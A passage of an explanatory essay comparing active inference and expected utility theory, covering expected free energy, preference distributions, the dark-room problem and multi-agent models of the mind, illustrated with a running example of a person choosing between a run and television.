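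This deals with observations the agent already has. To choose what to do next, it needs to score observations it might receive, and for this it uses *expected free energy*. Sweeney, Ruiz-Serra and Harré (2025), in *Decision, Inference, and Information*, give two equivalent forms for a single step. If the agent takes action a, reaches state s′ and observes o′, then

G(a) = KL[q(o′ | a) ‖ p*(o′)] + E[H(p(o′ | s′))]

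G(a) = −E[ln p*(o′)] − I(s′; o′ | a),

where E is an average over what the agent predicts will happen if it takes the action. The first line is *risk* plus *ambiguity*, and the second is minus *pragmatic value* minus *epistemic value*. The agent favours actions with a low G.

- Risk is the divergence of predicted observations from the preference distribution p*. It is zero if the two match exactly.
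- Ambiguity is how uncertain the observation would still be, on average, if the agent knew the hidden state. H stands for entropy, the average surprisal of a distribution.
- Pragmatic value is the average of ln p* over the predicted observations. It equals expected utility if we take ln p* as the utility function.
- Epistemic value is the expected information gain: how much the agent expects the observation to reduce its uncertainty about the hidden state.

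Suppose Anna thinks her knee is equally likely to have healed or not. If it has, a run will be good with probability 0.9 and miserable with probability 0.1. If it hasn't, these probabilities are reversed. Her preference distribution gives 0.6 to a good run, 0.3 to an evening of television and 0.1 to a miserable run.

| Action | Risk | Ambiguity | Pragmatic value | Epistemic value | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
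| Run | 0.71 | 0.33 | −1.41 | 0.37 | 1.04 |
| Television | 1.20 | 0 | −1.20 | 0 | 1.20 |

Television has the higher pragmatic value, so Anna would stay in if nothing else counted. But she would learn about her knee by running. A good run would raise her probability that it has healed from 0.5 to 0.9, and a miserable one would lower it to 0.1. This information is worth 0.37, enough to make running the better option. It lowers G even if Anna never intends to run again, whereas in the utility model a forecast was valuable only because it could improve a later decision.

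In Sweeney and colleagues' version, the agent chooses each action with probability proportional to π₀(a) × exp(−γG(a)), where π₀ represents habit and γ is a precision that sets how much weight G has relative to habit. If habit alone would have Anna watch television on 80 per cent of evenings, she runs on about 23 per cent of evenings when γ is 1 and about 57 per cent when γ is 10. Moving next to the park could therefore change the G of running at once but change her behaviour much less.

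This is a strong version of the model because one formula covers pursuing goals, seeking information and acting from habit, whereas designers of other learning systems often add curiosity as a separate bonus. But Sweeney and colleagues call the idea that agents minimise expected free energy a modelling postulate, comparable to the assumption that agents maximise expected utility. Whether people choose this way is an empirical question.

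### Where the preference distribution comes from

Telling a system to reduce prediction error doesn't give it a goal until we specify which two things the error is the difference between. *Clarifying Value Alignment in Predictive Processing* (2022) makes this point against William Ratoff, who argued that an AI system with a predictive architecture would probably be safe because it would learn to behave as people do. If the error is the difference between sensory data and predictions of those data, a system trained on human behaviour would act like an average human. But if it is the difference between the current state of the world and a desired one, the same architecture can pursue any goal, depending on which state its designers choose.

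Simulations by Sajid and colleagues show how much depends on this choice. Their agents crossed a frozen lake, a grid of nine squares with a frisbee on one and a hole in another, and scored 100 for reaching the frisbee. One agent's preference distribution made the frisbee about 3,000 times as probable as the hole, and it averaged 99.9. Another had the same model of the lake but no preferences, and it averaged 50.0 because it reached the frisbee and fell into the hole equally often. It could learn where both were from either outcome, so it had no reason to favour one, and once it knew the lake well, it had little reason to choose any particular action.

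Researchers usually write the preference distribution by hand and have paid little attention to how its form affects behaviour. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, tested this by training agents to cross a three-by-three grid from the top left corner to the bottom right. Some agents had *hard* goals, which put nearly all the probability on one square, and others had *soft* goals, which spread it over several squares, with more on those nearer the target. Half of each group also had *goal shaping*, a different preference distribution for each step that marked out a route, while the rest had a single distribution for the final goal. Each of the four combinations had ten agents, and each agent made 200 attempts. Six of the 256 possible sequences of four moves led to the goal.

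All the agents with hard goals and shaping succeeded on every attempt from the eighth onwards. Those with soft goals and shaping learned more slowly and still failed occasionally later. Without shaping, performance improved, dropped sharply around the fiftieth attempt and then recovered. At least 60 per cent of these agents reached the goal on most later attempts, and those with soft goals did slightly better than those with hard ones. The agents without shaping eventually discovered all six routes, while the shaped agents kept to the first one they learned. The agents without shaping might therefore cope better if something blocked a path.

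Some of the unshaped agents' mistakes came from the risk term. Suppose a hard preference gives the goal square a probability of 0.92 and each of the other eight 0.01. If the agent is certain that a move will take it to one of those eight, the risk of that move is 4.6. If it has no idea where the move will lead and gives all nine squares equal probability, the risk is only 1.9. A familiar route to the goal crosses three other squares first, so its four moves have a total risk of about 13.9. Four moves along an unfamiliar route total about 7.6, even if the route leads nowhere. This makes the agents try unfamiliar routes, which helps them learn, but a low risk score does not always indicate progress towards what the agent prefers.

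Much of the agents' behaviour in this toy problem came from the researchers' choices about p*. Torresan and colleagues conclude that specifying a preference distribution is effectively designing a reward function, and that the two approaches have more in common than their advocates often claim. The experiment is not evidence about human brains.

An agent can also learn its preferences. Sajid and colleagues describe agents that come to prefer the outcomes they have found they can achieve, and then settle into a niche where those outcomes recur. An agent may settle where rewards are lowest, which can look perverse to someone who wants it to collect rewards. Anna may likewise have come to prefer television by watching it. If so, her preference is real enough to direct her behaviour, but it would be odd to cite it as evidence that television is good for her.

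### The dark room

If people act to reduce surprise, they should apparently find a dark, silent room and stay there, since nothing surprising would happen. This is the *dark-room problem*. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* quotes a recent version by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who argues that because such a life has limited appeal, perception and action must be for something more than reducing surprise.

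Friston, Thornton and Clark replied in 2012 that surprise is always relative to a model. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* distinguishes the entropy of the states an agent visits, which a dark room would reduce, from the long-term surprisal of those states given the agent's own model, which is what the agent minimises. That model includes both innate expectations, such as not becoming dehydrated, and learned ones. If Anna's model gives an evening in total darkness a probability of 0.001 and an ordinary evening a probability of 0.2, their surprisals are 6.9 and 1.6. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* notes that a bat might expect something different.

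Expected free energy gives an agent another reason to leave the dark room. If the agent has no preferences, p* gives every observation the same probability, so all actions have equal pragmatic value and can differ only in epistemic value. Staying in a completely dark room has no epistemic value, because the agent would see the same thing whatever the hidden state was. Any action that might teach it something scores better. This reason disappears once there is nothing left to learn, as it did for the agent on the frozen lake.

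The reply succeeds against the original objection, since the theory doesn't imply that people should sit in the dark. But the philosopher Colin Klein and the psychologists Zekun Sun and Chaz Firestone have raised a harder problem about motivation, which the reply doesn't solve. People leave dark rooms to eat, to see friends and to find out what is going on. A theorist can explain each of these by adding an expectation of food, company or news, but the resulting list looks very much like a list of desires. If Anna instead spent a month in a dark room on a meditation retreat, we could explain that too by adding an expectation of darkness.

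Such explanations have content only if we can identify the expectations independently of the behaviour. Physiologists can measure the temperature at which a body begins to sweat and then predict what it will do in a hot room. It is much harder to measure how strongly Anna expects to be running at seven o'clock without watching what she does then.

### Worley's proposal

Gordon Worley, who writes about AI alignment, has proposed grounding all human values in prediction error. He models the brain as a hierarchy of control systems that each compare an input with a *set point*, as a thermostat does. A system's signal is positive when its error is small, negative when its error is large, and neutral when it has too little information. In this model, "good" and "bad" are our names for how these signals feel. We have mixed feelings when different systems produce different signals. Desiring something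 means noticing a large error and acting to reduce it.

Worley hopes this theory will help people who want AI systems to act on human values. Inferring someone's values from her behaviour requires many assumptions about the mental states behind it. If values consist of error signals, measuring brain activity might require fewer. He accepts that nobody can yet confirm that the brain works like this, and that the theory risks producing plausible stories that no one can test.

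One reader objected that solitary confinement is predictable but bad and children are unpredictable but good, and asked what would count as evidence against the theory. Worley answered that some set points change slowly or never. A prisoner's need for company would keep producing prediction errors no matter how well she could predict her day.

The AI researcher Abram Demski raised a more general objection about learning. Learning agents often do better when engineers reward them for entering unpredictable situations, because they have the most to learn there. Evolution might have given people a similar reward, and they do seem to enjoy variety. They like music that repeatedly sets up and breaks expectations, especially when a deeper pattern explains the exceptions. Worley replied that one control system could monitor total error and produce a negative signal when there was too little, which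 we would feel as restlessness. Demski doubted that this would work. If every other part of the brain acts to reduce error, the one part that acts to increase it would have to override or get around all the others.

Expected free energy partly answers Demski's objection because it rewards information gain directly. The simpler rule of avoiding error has no such reward, so this answer supports later versions of active inference more than it supports Worley's account.

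Demski also explained why the evidence for error minimisation can seem stronger than it is. Any agent that has learned its environment well will repeat actions that worked before and return to similar situations, whatever it values. If Anna eats the same three dinners every week, she might like familiarity, or she might just like those dinners. Her behaviour is predictable in both cases, so it isn't enough to show that she seeks predictability.

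His most technical objection is that a predictive system learns by adjusting each prediction towards what it then observes, which gives it no reason to arrange the world so that later predictions come true. Fixing one of its predictions in place might just give it a permanently false belief, not make it plan. Another commenter replied that predictions often cover whole sequences. Someone who hears the first notes of "Happy Birthday" implicitly predicts the next thirty seconds, so an error now can influence what happens later. This might be enough for singing a familiar song, but deciding whether to train for a race next spring seems to need an explicit comparison of possible futures, of the kind expected free energy provides.

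Others questioned whether "prediction" was the right word for a model that someone changes reality to fit, since that is more like an intention. Worley was happy to talk about set points instead, and said his idea increasingly looked like ordinary control systems, which keep a variable near a target. This makes his view easier to believe, since bodies certainly regulate many variables. But it also gives up most of what was distinctive about the view, because blood sugar can have a target without anything in the body predicting that it will be met.

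Locating values in signals is also a problem because people usually want things to happen in the world, and heroin can produce the right signals without those things happening. An AI system that measured only the signals might conclude that everyone wanted heroin. To avoid this, it would have to work out what the signals were about, which would mean studying people's behaviour and surroundings again.

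### Whether a prediction can do the work of a desire

A very precise prediction can resemble a desire in its direction of fit, because it resists revision and leads to action. Filan put a case to Kulveit in which the resemblance seems to fail. Suppose someone who wants tea predicts that her visual field will contain a cup, and she has a picture of a cup beside her. Looking at the picture would reduce her prediction error, but it wouldn't get her any tea. A defender of the predictive account can add the weight of the cup and the taste of the tea to the prediction, but the more detail he adds, the more he relies on already knowing what she wants.

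The difference between predicting and wanting is clearer in planning. If Anna firmly predicts that she will run tonight, she can take the run for granted, so she turns down a dinner invitation and doesn't think about what would happen if she stayed in. If she wants to run but is unsure that she will, she pays attention to what might stop her, so she puts her shoes by the door and asks a friend to call at six. Demski used this contrast to argue that believing something and wanting it have different consequences, so a theory that treats them as one state has to explain why people find the distinction so useful.

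Current versions of active inference mostly avoid the problem by keeping preferences separate from beliefs. Sweeney and colleagues define the preference distribution separately from the generative model and hold it fixed while the agent's beliefs change. In the frozen lake and the grid, too, the agent's beliefs about where a move would take it were distinct from its preferences about where to be. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues, including Friston, go further in *Active Inference* (2026) and say that the theory explicitly preserves the traditional distinction between beliefs and desires. Beliefs are the agent's probabilities for hidden states after it has seen the evidence, and desires are its prior preferences over observations.

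In the temperature example, the estimate can then be 38.0 while p* is concentrated around 37.0. The feverish person knows she is hot, and her preference still gives her a reason to cool down. This describes wanting better than the single precise prediction did, but it weakens the claim that desires are a kind of belief. Desires and beliefs are both probability distributions that the agent uses in the same formula, but they respond differently to evidence and affect action differently.

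Defenders of the original claim can reply that p* is still a sort of prediction. Sweeney and colleagues describe preferred outcomes as those characteristic of the kind of system in question, so p* might represent what a healthy human being typically observes, rather than what a particular person will observe tonight. This reading suits body temperature, because people who spend long at 42 °C tend not to survive, but it suits ambitions less well. Very few people run a marathon, and someone who wants to run one need not think that marathons are typical of people in general or of her own past.

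The claim that wanting is predicting is most plausible for habits. In the formula for choosing actions, π₀ is the probability, before Anna has considered the alternatives, that she will watch television, and it also makes her more likely to watch it. Her wish to run doesn't work like this, because her p* can assign a good run a probability of 0.6 for years while she correctly expects to spend most evenings on the sofa.

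## The mind as several parties with different aims

Active inference can represent Anna's wish to run and her habit of watching television in one formula, but it gives her a single preference distribution, just as the utility model gives her a single utility function. On a third view, Anna as a whole has neither, although several parts of her may each have a utility function.

The best argument for this view is that coherence is much easier for a part than for a whole person. Suppose one system in Anna's brain tracks only how tired she is and has a target for it. The system can rank any two states by their distance from the target, so its ranking is complete and has no cycles. If it ranks lotteries by their average squared distance from the target, it also satisfies continuity and independence, with minus the squared distance as its utility. Another system could do the same for fitness. The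 difficulty arises when a choice would make Anna both fitter and more tired, because neither system has a rate for trading fitness against tiredness.

In *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment*, Kulveit suggests that people's behaviour fits this pattern. They seem fairly consistent when they exchange money for shares, but much less so when money, free time and friendship are all involved. For example, someone might queue for an hour to save £5 and then turn down an hour's overtime for £20. Kulveit bases the claim on impression rather than measurement, and a defender of the utility model could reply that overtime is more unpleasant than queuing.

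### Minsky and Ainslie

The AI researcher Marvin Minsky argued in *The Society of Mind* (1986) that intelligence comes from many small agents, none of which is intelligent. In one of his examples, a child plays with blocks, and one agent in the child's mind builds towers while another knocks them down. Both belong to a larger agent for play, which competes with agents for eating and sleeping. If the builder and the wrecker conflict for too long, play loses control and the child goes off to eat. Anna might likewise spend ten minutes failing to choose between two running routes and end up watching television, even if she would have preferred either run.

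The psychiatrist George Ainslie divided each person by time instead. In *Picoeconomics* (1992), he started from evidence that a reward's value falls steeply over the first part of a delay and more gradually after that. In a simple version, a reward's present value is its size divided by one plus the delay in days. Suppose television gives Anna a reward of 6 immediately, and a run gives her a reward of 10 a day later, when she feels better for it. When she chooses, television is worth 6 and the run 10/2 = 5, so she stays in. A day earlier, television was worth 6/2 = 3 and the run 10/3 ≈ 3.3, so she planned to run.

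Ainslie described a person's earlier and later states as bargaining with each other, much like players in a repeated game. If Anna thinks tonight's choice will set a precedent for the next three evenings, she is choosing between four runs, worth about 12.8 in total, and four evenings of television, worth 12.5, so she goes for a run. On this account, her willpower depends on her expecting to keep to the rule, and a single exception can badly weaken that expectation.

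### Subagents that signal error

Kulveit looked for something between Minsky's agents, which he thought were often too simple, and the "subpersonalities" that some psychologists describe. Subpersonalities are almost complete people, so explaining a person as a group of them doesn't explain very much.

In his model, a subagent forms around each fixed prediction that evolution supplies, such as not being hungry, and creates pressure to act when its variable differs from the predicted value. Hunger is a fairly simple variable, but tracking social status requires a model of what other people think. The status subagent's target is therefore an abstract quantity several layers up in the brain's model of the world, and the subagent has no direct contact with those people.

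For each subagent, the others are part of the environment and sometimes get in its way. Kulveit supposes that some subagents have enough computing power to model their rivals, which makes their interaction a game in the game-theoretic sense. People are conscious of very little of this. He thinks the conscious part of the mind spends much of its effort dealing with other people and justifying the person's behaviour to them. If so, Anna's remark to her friend on Sunday that she would rather run may have been poor evidence about the balance between her other parts.

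Kulveit gave a probability of 0.95 to predictive processing as a theory of perception, 0.6 to active inference as a basic mechanism of the brain, and 0.8 to the multi-agent picture. His evidence for the multi-agent picture came from introspection, meditation, some styles of psychotherapy, and the fact that people often seem to work against themselves. This is weak evidence for separate mechanisms in the brain, since talking to one's "parts" in therapy could help even if no such parts existed. He knew of no earlier attempt to combine subagents with predictive processing, and he thought fitting a numerical version to people was not yet feasible. He has since co-founded a research group that studies systems composed of humans and AIs, work he discussed with Filan in 2024.

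### A prisoner's dilemma inside one person

Suppose Anna has one subagent for fitness and another for rest, and each can send a weak or a strong signal. The table shows how well each outcome meets the two subagents' targets, with the result for fitness listed first.

| | Rest signals weakly | Rest signals strongly |
|---|---|---|
| **Fitness signals weakly** | Short run, then television: 3, 3 | Television all evening: 0, 5 |
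| **Fitness signals strongly** | Long run: 5, 0 | Guilty evening on the sofa: 1, 1 |

The fitness subagent scores higher with a strong signal whatever the rest subagent does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0). The same is true for the rest subagent, so both signal strongly, and Anna spends the evening on the sofa feeling guilty, without getting much exercise or rest. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, and the result is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that neither subagent can do better by changing only its own behaviour. Any utility function for Anna that rises when both subagents do better would rank the short run above the guilty evening.

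Kulveit asks what happens if we treat the outcomes of a repeated prisoner's dilemma between subagents as the choices of a single agent. Suppose each of Anna's two subagents starts with a weak signal and then copies what the other did the evening before. Anna takes a short run every evening until, one Wednesday, the fitness subagent sends a strong signal by mistake. She goes for a long run that evening, watches television all Thursday evening, goes for another long run on Friday, and keeps alternating. Her options and the subagents' targets stay the same, yet her choices don't follow any fixed ranking of the outcomes.

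An observer could still fit a utility function to this record by adding a taste for variety or by letting utility depend on what Anna did the day before. But the observer couldn't tell from that function that one more mistake could restore the compromise. The two-part model predicts that this could happen if the rest subagent sends a weak signal on an evening when it should have sent a strong one.

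Kulveit doesn't explain how a subagent could choose the strength of its signal. In predictive processing, the weight of an error depends on its precision, so a subagent would need some way to raise the precision of its own errors in order to exaggerate. Without an explanation of how it could do this, the prisoner's dilemma shows what conflict between parts could lead to, but we don't know whether it happens in brains.

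### When the whole looks like one agent

Kulveit expects a person to behave much like a utility maximiser when a single subagent is in control and the decision doesn't require complicated modelling. This is most likely in a narrow domain. People might therefore look more coherent in experiments with small sums of money than they are when deciding whether to change jobs or have children.

Successful bargaining can have the same effect. If Anna's two subagents settle on the short run, she will choose it consistently for as long as the agreement lasts. But an injury might change their relative influence and lead to a different agreement, so her preferences could be coherent every evening but change from month to month. Her behaviour is furthest from utility maximisation when the subagents are stuck in an equilibrium that is bad for both.

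The model also represents differences that can't be seen from outside. Anna might watch television happily, or only after an hour of arguing with herself. Kulveit points out that many methods for learning what people want record only the outcome of such a conflict, even though having the conflict feels very different from not having it.

### A committee that must agree

Another argument for subagents requires no claims about the brain. In *Why Subagents?*, John Wentworth (2019) considers a committee whose members each have a utility function. The committee accepts a change only if no member loses by it. His example is pizza toppings, but Anna's evenings work the same way. The numbers below are each member's utilities.

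| Evening | Fitness | Rest |
|---|---|---|
| Overtime at work | 0 | 0 |
| Run | 3 | 1 |
| Television | 1 | 3 |
| Short run, then television | 3 | 3 |

The committee would exchange overtime for anything else. It would also exchange a run for a short run followed by television, because the fitness member loses nothing and the rest member gains. But it won't exchange a run for television, which is worse for fitness, or television for a run, which is worse for rest, so Anna keeps whichever of the two she already has.

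Her preferences are therefore incomplete. Even if a snack raises television's value to the rest member from 3 to 4, the fitness member still blocks the switch from running to television. No ordinary utility function can represent these preferences. If the run had higher utility, she would get up from the sofa, and if television did, she would abandon the run. If they were equal, adding the snack would be enough to make her switch to television.

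Wentworth shows that we can still write what he calls a *weak* utility function, which gives the right answer wherever Anna does have a preference. One such function ranks the options, from worst to best, as overtime, run, television, and the combination. Another swaps the run and television. If we use either one alone, we treat the missing preference as something we haven't found out yet, although Anna has a definite tendency to stay with what she has.

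The two rankings solve the problem if each belongs to one member of a committee that accepts exactly the changes that move up both rankings. Such a committee can represent any preferences over a finite set of options, as long as they contain no cycles. The smallest number of members needed is called the *order dimension* of the preferences. It is two in this example, and one for a person with an ordinary utility function.

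Committees can also represent preferences that depend on the past. Wentworth imagines a traveller who prefers New York to Boston after arriving from Washington, but Boston to New York after arriving from Philadelphia. We can describe this without contradiction by treating New York as two states that look the same from outside. No trade leads directly from one state to the other, so the traveller needs no preference between them.

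Wentworth recalls in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that he came to the subject by asking what utility function the world's financial markets have. He concluded that they have none, because their behaviour depends on how wealth is distributed among the traders. Suppose a cautious investor keeps a fifth of her wealth in shares and a bold one keeps four fifths. If each has £100, they hold £100 of shares in total. If the bold investor then loses £50 to the cautious one, their total wealth is the same, but at the same prices they now want only £70 of shares.

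It may be impossible to extract money from a market like this through a series of trades. But a character in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* (2023) points out that a utility maximiser must also never pass up free money. Anna's committee can fail this test. Suppose one offer lowers fitness by 2 and raises rest by 3, and another lowers rest by 2 and raises fitness by 3. The committee rejects each offer in turn, although accepting both would have made each member better off by 1.

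Wentworth would bet that a complete scan of a human brain would reveal several optimisers negotiating with each other. The theorem is weak evidence for this, because it shows only that a committee could produce certain choices. One reader worried that such theorems prove too much, since people who talk about subagents in the mind usually mean more than gaps in someone's preferences. For example, Anna might have no preference between two holidays because she knows too little about them or hasn't had time to compare them.

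The committee also doesn't settle her most common decision, because its members approve both the run and television when she finishes work. If she starts watching television first, the rest member will block a full run, though it would still accept a short one followed by television. This plausibly describes many evenings, but it explains them mostly by what she happens to do first. Wentworth also left uncertainty out of the theorem, and describes extending it to committees whose members have probabilities as an open problem.

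### Markets, auctions and votes

A fuller theory would explain how the parts reach a decision when they disagree. Richard Ngo proposed one in 2025, which he calls *coalitional agency*. He thinks active inference lacks an account of strategic conflict between a single agent's goals, even though one goal is often the biggest obstacle to another. He defines a subagent as a cluster of beliefs and goals that is roughly consistent internally. A subagent might cover a single object under a strict standard of consistency, or could be as large as an ideology under a looser one.

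Harsanyi's theorem supports combining utility maximisers by taking a weighted average of their utilities. Ngo considers this too inflexible, and it gives the parts of a mind a reason to misreport what they want. He looks for *incentive-compatible* procedures, in which each part does best by being honest, and suggests a different one for each of three tasks.

For predictions, he suggests a market. Active inference would normally combine two predictions by weighting each by its precision. If one subagent predicts that a run will score 8 out of 10 and another predicts 2, with equal precision, the average is 5. But if the first claims three times its real precision, the average rises to 6.5. Now suppose a market sells a share for 0.5 that pays 1 if the run is good. A subagent that gives a good run a probability of 0.8 expects to gain 0.3 by buying one, but if it is regularly overconfident, it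 will lose its wealth and its influence on later prices. The market also corrects inconsistent beliefs. If shares in a good run cost 0.7 and shares in a miserable run cost 0.5, a trader can sell one of each for 1.2 and pay out at most 1, since the run can't be both.

A market works less well for actions than for predictions. A trader can profit by correctly predicting any piece of a complicated plan, but carrying out the plan requires control over all of it. Ngo therefore suggests auctions, in which subagents bid for the right to carry out a plan and receive the reward it produces. A subagent that expects a reward of 6 has no reason to bid more than 6, so it gains nothing by overselling a plan.

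Values need a third procedure, because no later observation reveals which values were correct. Ngo suggests voting, perhaps by a method that selects each voter's favourite with a probability equal to its share of the votes. Suppose Anna's fitness and rest subagents have equal votes and the payoffs from the prisoner's dilemma. If both vote for their favourites, each has an even chance of getting 5 or 0, which averages 2.5. If both vote for the short run instead, each gets 3 for certain. The method therefore encourages compromise, though it also rewards subagents for starting with extreme demands. The vote produces a probability distribution over outcomes, so the agent can score a plan by how far it diverges from that distribution, much as active inference scores risk against p*.

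The prices in the market would then be the whole agent's beliefs, and the results of the votes would be its goals. Ngo hopes that utility maximisers who bargained over how to make decisions would often arrive at something similar. He calls the work vague and tentative, and says he is confused about how minimising expected free energy works. He also accepts that incentive-compatible procedures are hard to design. If the theory is meant to describe brains, something in them must play the role of money, and he doesn't say what.

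One commenter thought the coalition was unnecessary, because a single agent could consult any number of others and do what their coalition would endorse. Ngo replied that economists could in principle describe a company as a set of contracts between individuals, but still find it useful to talk about companies. By that standard, subagents are worth including in a model of Anna if they make her easier to predict or understand.

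### Whether the conflict follows from prediction

A commenter on Kulveit's post agreed with much of his conclusion but thought that predictive processing did little to support it. Under predictive processing, a system that reduces prediction error counts as a unified agent. As the commenter understood Friston, even clumps of matter eventually come to behave like such agents, so a collection of subagents presumably should too. Someone can believe that the mind is divided without accepting predictive processing.

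Kulveit answered that the subagents appear only after we extend predictive processing with action, special predictions such as not being hungry, and interactions between those predictions. This is a reasonable defence of the model, but it largely concedes that subagents don't follow from predictive processing alone. His probabilities also suggest that the multi-agent picture doesn't depend on active inference. He gave it 0.8 and active inference only 0.6, but a claim can't be more probable than one it depends on.

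Unified parts also may not make a unified whole. In *Factorised Active Inference for Strategic Multi-Agent Interactions*, Ruiz-Serra, Sweeney and Harré (2024) simulated active inference agents playing repeated games with each other, and found that the agents did not necessarily minimise expected free energy for the group. By analogy, every part of Anna could be an ideal active inference agent without Anna being one. However, the simulation used separate agents rather than parts of a brain, and it doesn't refute Friston's more general principle, which concerns a different quantity.

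The same commenter also raised a more optimistic objection, that if a mind really is a collection of agents with utility functions, helping the person should not be too hard, provided we can find a fair way to divide utility between them. In the prisoner's dilemma table, almost any idea of fairness favours the short run followed by television. Kulveit also expects subagents to agree easily on some things, such as avoiding a horrible death.

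Fairness is harder to define when the parts want very different things. Adding up their utilities requires a common scale, just as it does for separate people. The mathematician John Nash's bargaining rule avoids this by multiplying together each side's gain over what it would get without an agreement, and choosing the agreement with the largest product. But under that rule, a subagent does better if a breakdown would hurt it less than it would hurt its rival. A craving that could ruin Anna's whole evening might therefore get better terms than a mild wish to see her friends.

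A fair division also depends on how many parties there are. If we count tiredness and comfort as two subagents instead of one subagent for rest, they have two votes against fitness's one. Under Ngo's definition, both ways of counting could be correct.

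## Whether the two models are the same theory in different notation

Kulveit described each part of a mind by a value it predicts, while Wentworth described each member of his committee by a utility function. If a preference distribution is another way of writing a utility function, it makes no difference which we use, for a part of Anna or for all of her. Some researchers on active inference go further and hold that their theory contains expected utility theory as a special case. Translating between a preference distribution and a utility function is simple, and it works perfectly for one term of expected free energy. But the whole formula can rank options in a way that no expected utility maximiser could.

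### From probabilities to utilities and back

Sweeney and colleagues define the utility of an outcome as the logarithm of its preferred probability, u = ln p\*. If Anna's preference distribution gives 0.6 to a good run, 0.3 to television and 0.1 to a miserable run, her utilities are −0.51, −1.20 and −2.30. Pragmatic value, the average of ln p\*, then equals expected utility. If we rescale these numbers so that a miserable run gets 0 and a good run gets 1, television gets 0.61, almost the same as the 0.6 we found earlier from her choices between lotteries. *Active Inference with People* (2026), which uses expected free energy to design experiments as they run, also treats ln p\* as a reward function.

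To turn utilities into a preference distribution, we take the exponential of each utility and divide by the total, so that the results add up to 1. Adding a constant to every utility changes nothing, because the division removes it, but multiplying every utility by a constant changes the probabilities. Utilities of 1, 0.6 and 0 become probabilities of 0.49, 0.33 and 0.18, whereas 10, 6 and 0 become 0.98, 0.02 and less than 0.0001. Both sets of utilities represent the same preferences between lotteries. A preference distribution therefore specifies how steeply probability falls as outcomes get worse, which the utility function does not determine. This steepness has no effect on Anna's choices if she goes by pragmatic value alone.

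The translation also fails in some extreme cases. An outcome with a preferred probability of zero has a utility of minus infinity, so Anna would reject any lottery with a nonzero chance of it, which violates continuity. And some utility functions have no corresponding preference distribution. In Bernoulli's casino game, logarithmic utility would require probabilities proportional to the payouts of $2, $4, $8 and so on, which can't add up to 1.

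### Preferring to draw a card

Suppose Anna's preference distribution, p\*, gives 0.8 to running and 0.2 to television. She can run, watch television, or draw one of ten cards, eight marked "run" and two marked "watch television", and do what is written on it. She will see which activity happens, so there is no ambiguity, and expected free energy reduces to risk, the KL divergence of her predicted outcomes from p\*.

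| Option | Expected utility (higher is better) | KL divergence from p\* (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Run for certain | −0.223 | 0.223 |
| Draw a card | −0.500 | 0 |
| Television for certain | −1.609 | 1.609 |

She goes for a run if she maximises expected utility, but draws a card if she minimises KL divergence, because the pack matches her preference distribution exactly.

Preferring the draw to both of its possible results violates independence. Suppose all ten cards in a pack say "run", and two are replaced with "television". Anna prefers running to television, so under independence the replacement must make the pack worse, but it lowers the KL divergence from 0.223 to 0, which makes the pack better. The other three axioms still hold. Each option gets a single number, so the ranking is complete and transitive, and that number changes smoothly with the probabilities, so the ranking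 is also continuous. This doesn't settle whether violating independence is irrational.

The two columns of the table differ by the entropy of the predicted outcomes, which is 0.500 for the card draw and zero for the other two options. Sweeney and colleagues show that expected utility equals minus the KL divergence minus this entropy, so minimising KL divergence means maximising the sum of expected utility and entropy. In the other form of expected free energy, the same 0.500 appears as information gain, because Anna doesn't know which card she will draw and finds out by drawing it. When she went running, she learned something that was already true about her knee, but here she gets credit for resolving uncertainty that she created herself by choosing to draw.

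Sajid and colleagues say that we could interpret a reward function as a log preference or the reverse, but that maximising reward means trying to spend all one's time in the best state, whereas matching a distribution means spending time in each state in proportion to its preferred probability. If Anna likes to run on about 24 evenings a month and rest on the others, she can still satisfy every axiom, because her outcomes are whole months and her utility is highest for months with 24 runs. But this taste for variety doesn't explain the formula's stranger result, which is that she would draw a card even if she had only one free evening left in her life.

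Sweeney and colleagues offer another interpretation, based on how we score forecasters. If it rains on 80 per cent of days, a forecaster gets the best average logarithmic score by giving rain a probability of 0.8. In the same way, they say, Anna's preferences score best when they match what happens. But unlike the forecaster, who can change only her forecast, Anna has fixed preferences, p\*, and can change what happens. She gets the best average score, −0.223, by running every time, compared with −0.500 if she matches p\*.

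### Sharper preferences

The gap between the two rules depends on how sharp the preferences are. Let p\* be proportional to exp(βu), where β is a positive number. Then

KL = constant − β × (expected utility) − entropy,

so minimising the divergence means maximising expected utility plus entropy divided by β. In the card example β is 1. If we double it, the ratio between the two preferred probabilities rises from 4:1 to 16:1, so the target moves from 80:20 to about 94:6. Running for certain now has a divergence of 0.061 and the original pack 0.115, so Anna would run. She switches when β passes about 1.8.

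The entropy of two outcomes can't exceed 0.69, so its contribution shrinks towards zero as β grows. For any two lotteries with different expected utilities, a large enough β makes the KL ranking agree with expected utility. But no finite β makes the two rankings agree on every pair of lotteries. When β is 10, the target gives television a probability of about one in a million, and Anna would still slightly prefer a one-in-a-million chance of television to running for certain.

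Doubling every utility can therefore change the choices of someone who minimises KL divergence, but not those of someone who maximises expected utility. β also differs from the precision γ, which sets how reliably Anna picks the action with the lowest expected free energy. If we raise γ in the card example and ignore her habits, she just draws a card more reliably.

### Planning more than one step ahead

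Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, proved when an active inference agent also maximises reward. They assume that the agent already knows how its environment behaves and which states are rewarding. The preference distribution must put all its probability on the sequences of states with the highest total reward, which is the limiting case as β grows. Even then, the standard version of active inference is guaranteed to choose the best action in every situation only when it plans a single step ahead.

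The standard version has a problem with longer plans because it compares fixed sequences of actions. As *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) points out, a score for a fixed sequence doesn't represent how later actions would change after different observations. Suppose Anna will know in an hour whether it is going to rain, and both outcomes are equally likely. Running is worth 10 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains, and watching television is worth 6 either way. Swimming is worth 7, but only if she leaves now. "Wait, then run" averages 5 and "wait, then watch television" gets 6, so an agent that compares fixed sequences goes swimming. But if Anna waits, then runs if it is dry and watches television if it rains, she averages 8.

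A later, recursive version called *sophisticated inference* avoids this mistake by taking into account that the agent will choose again once it knows more. It works much like *backward induction*, which starts from the last decision. At seven Anna would run if it were dry and watch television otherwise, so waiting is worth 8, which is more than 7. Da Costa and colleagues show that this version can maximise reward over any finite number of steps. Friston and Thomas Parr, two of the theory's main developers, co-wrote the paper, which makes the limit they found in the standard version more convincing.

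### Whether one theory contains the other

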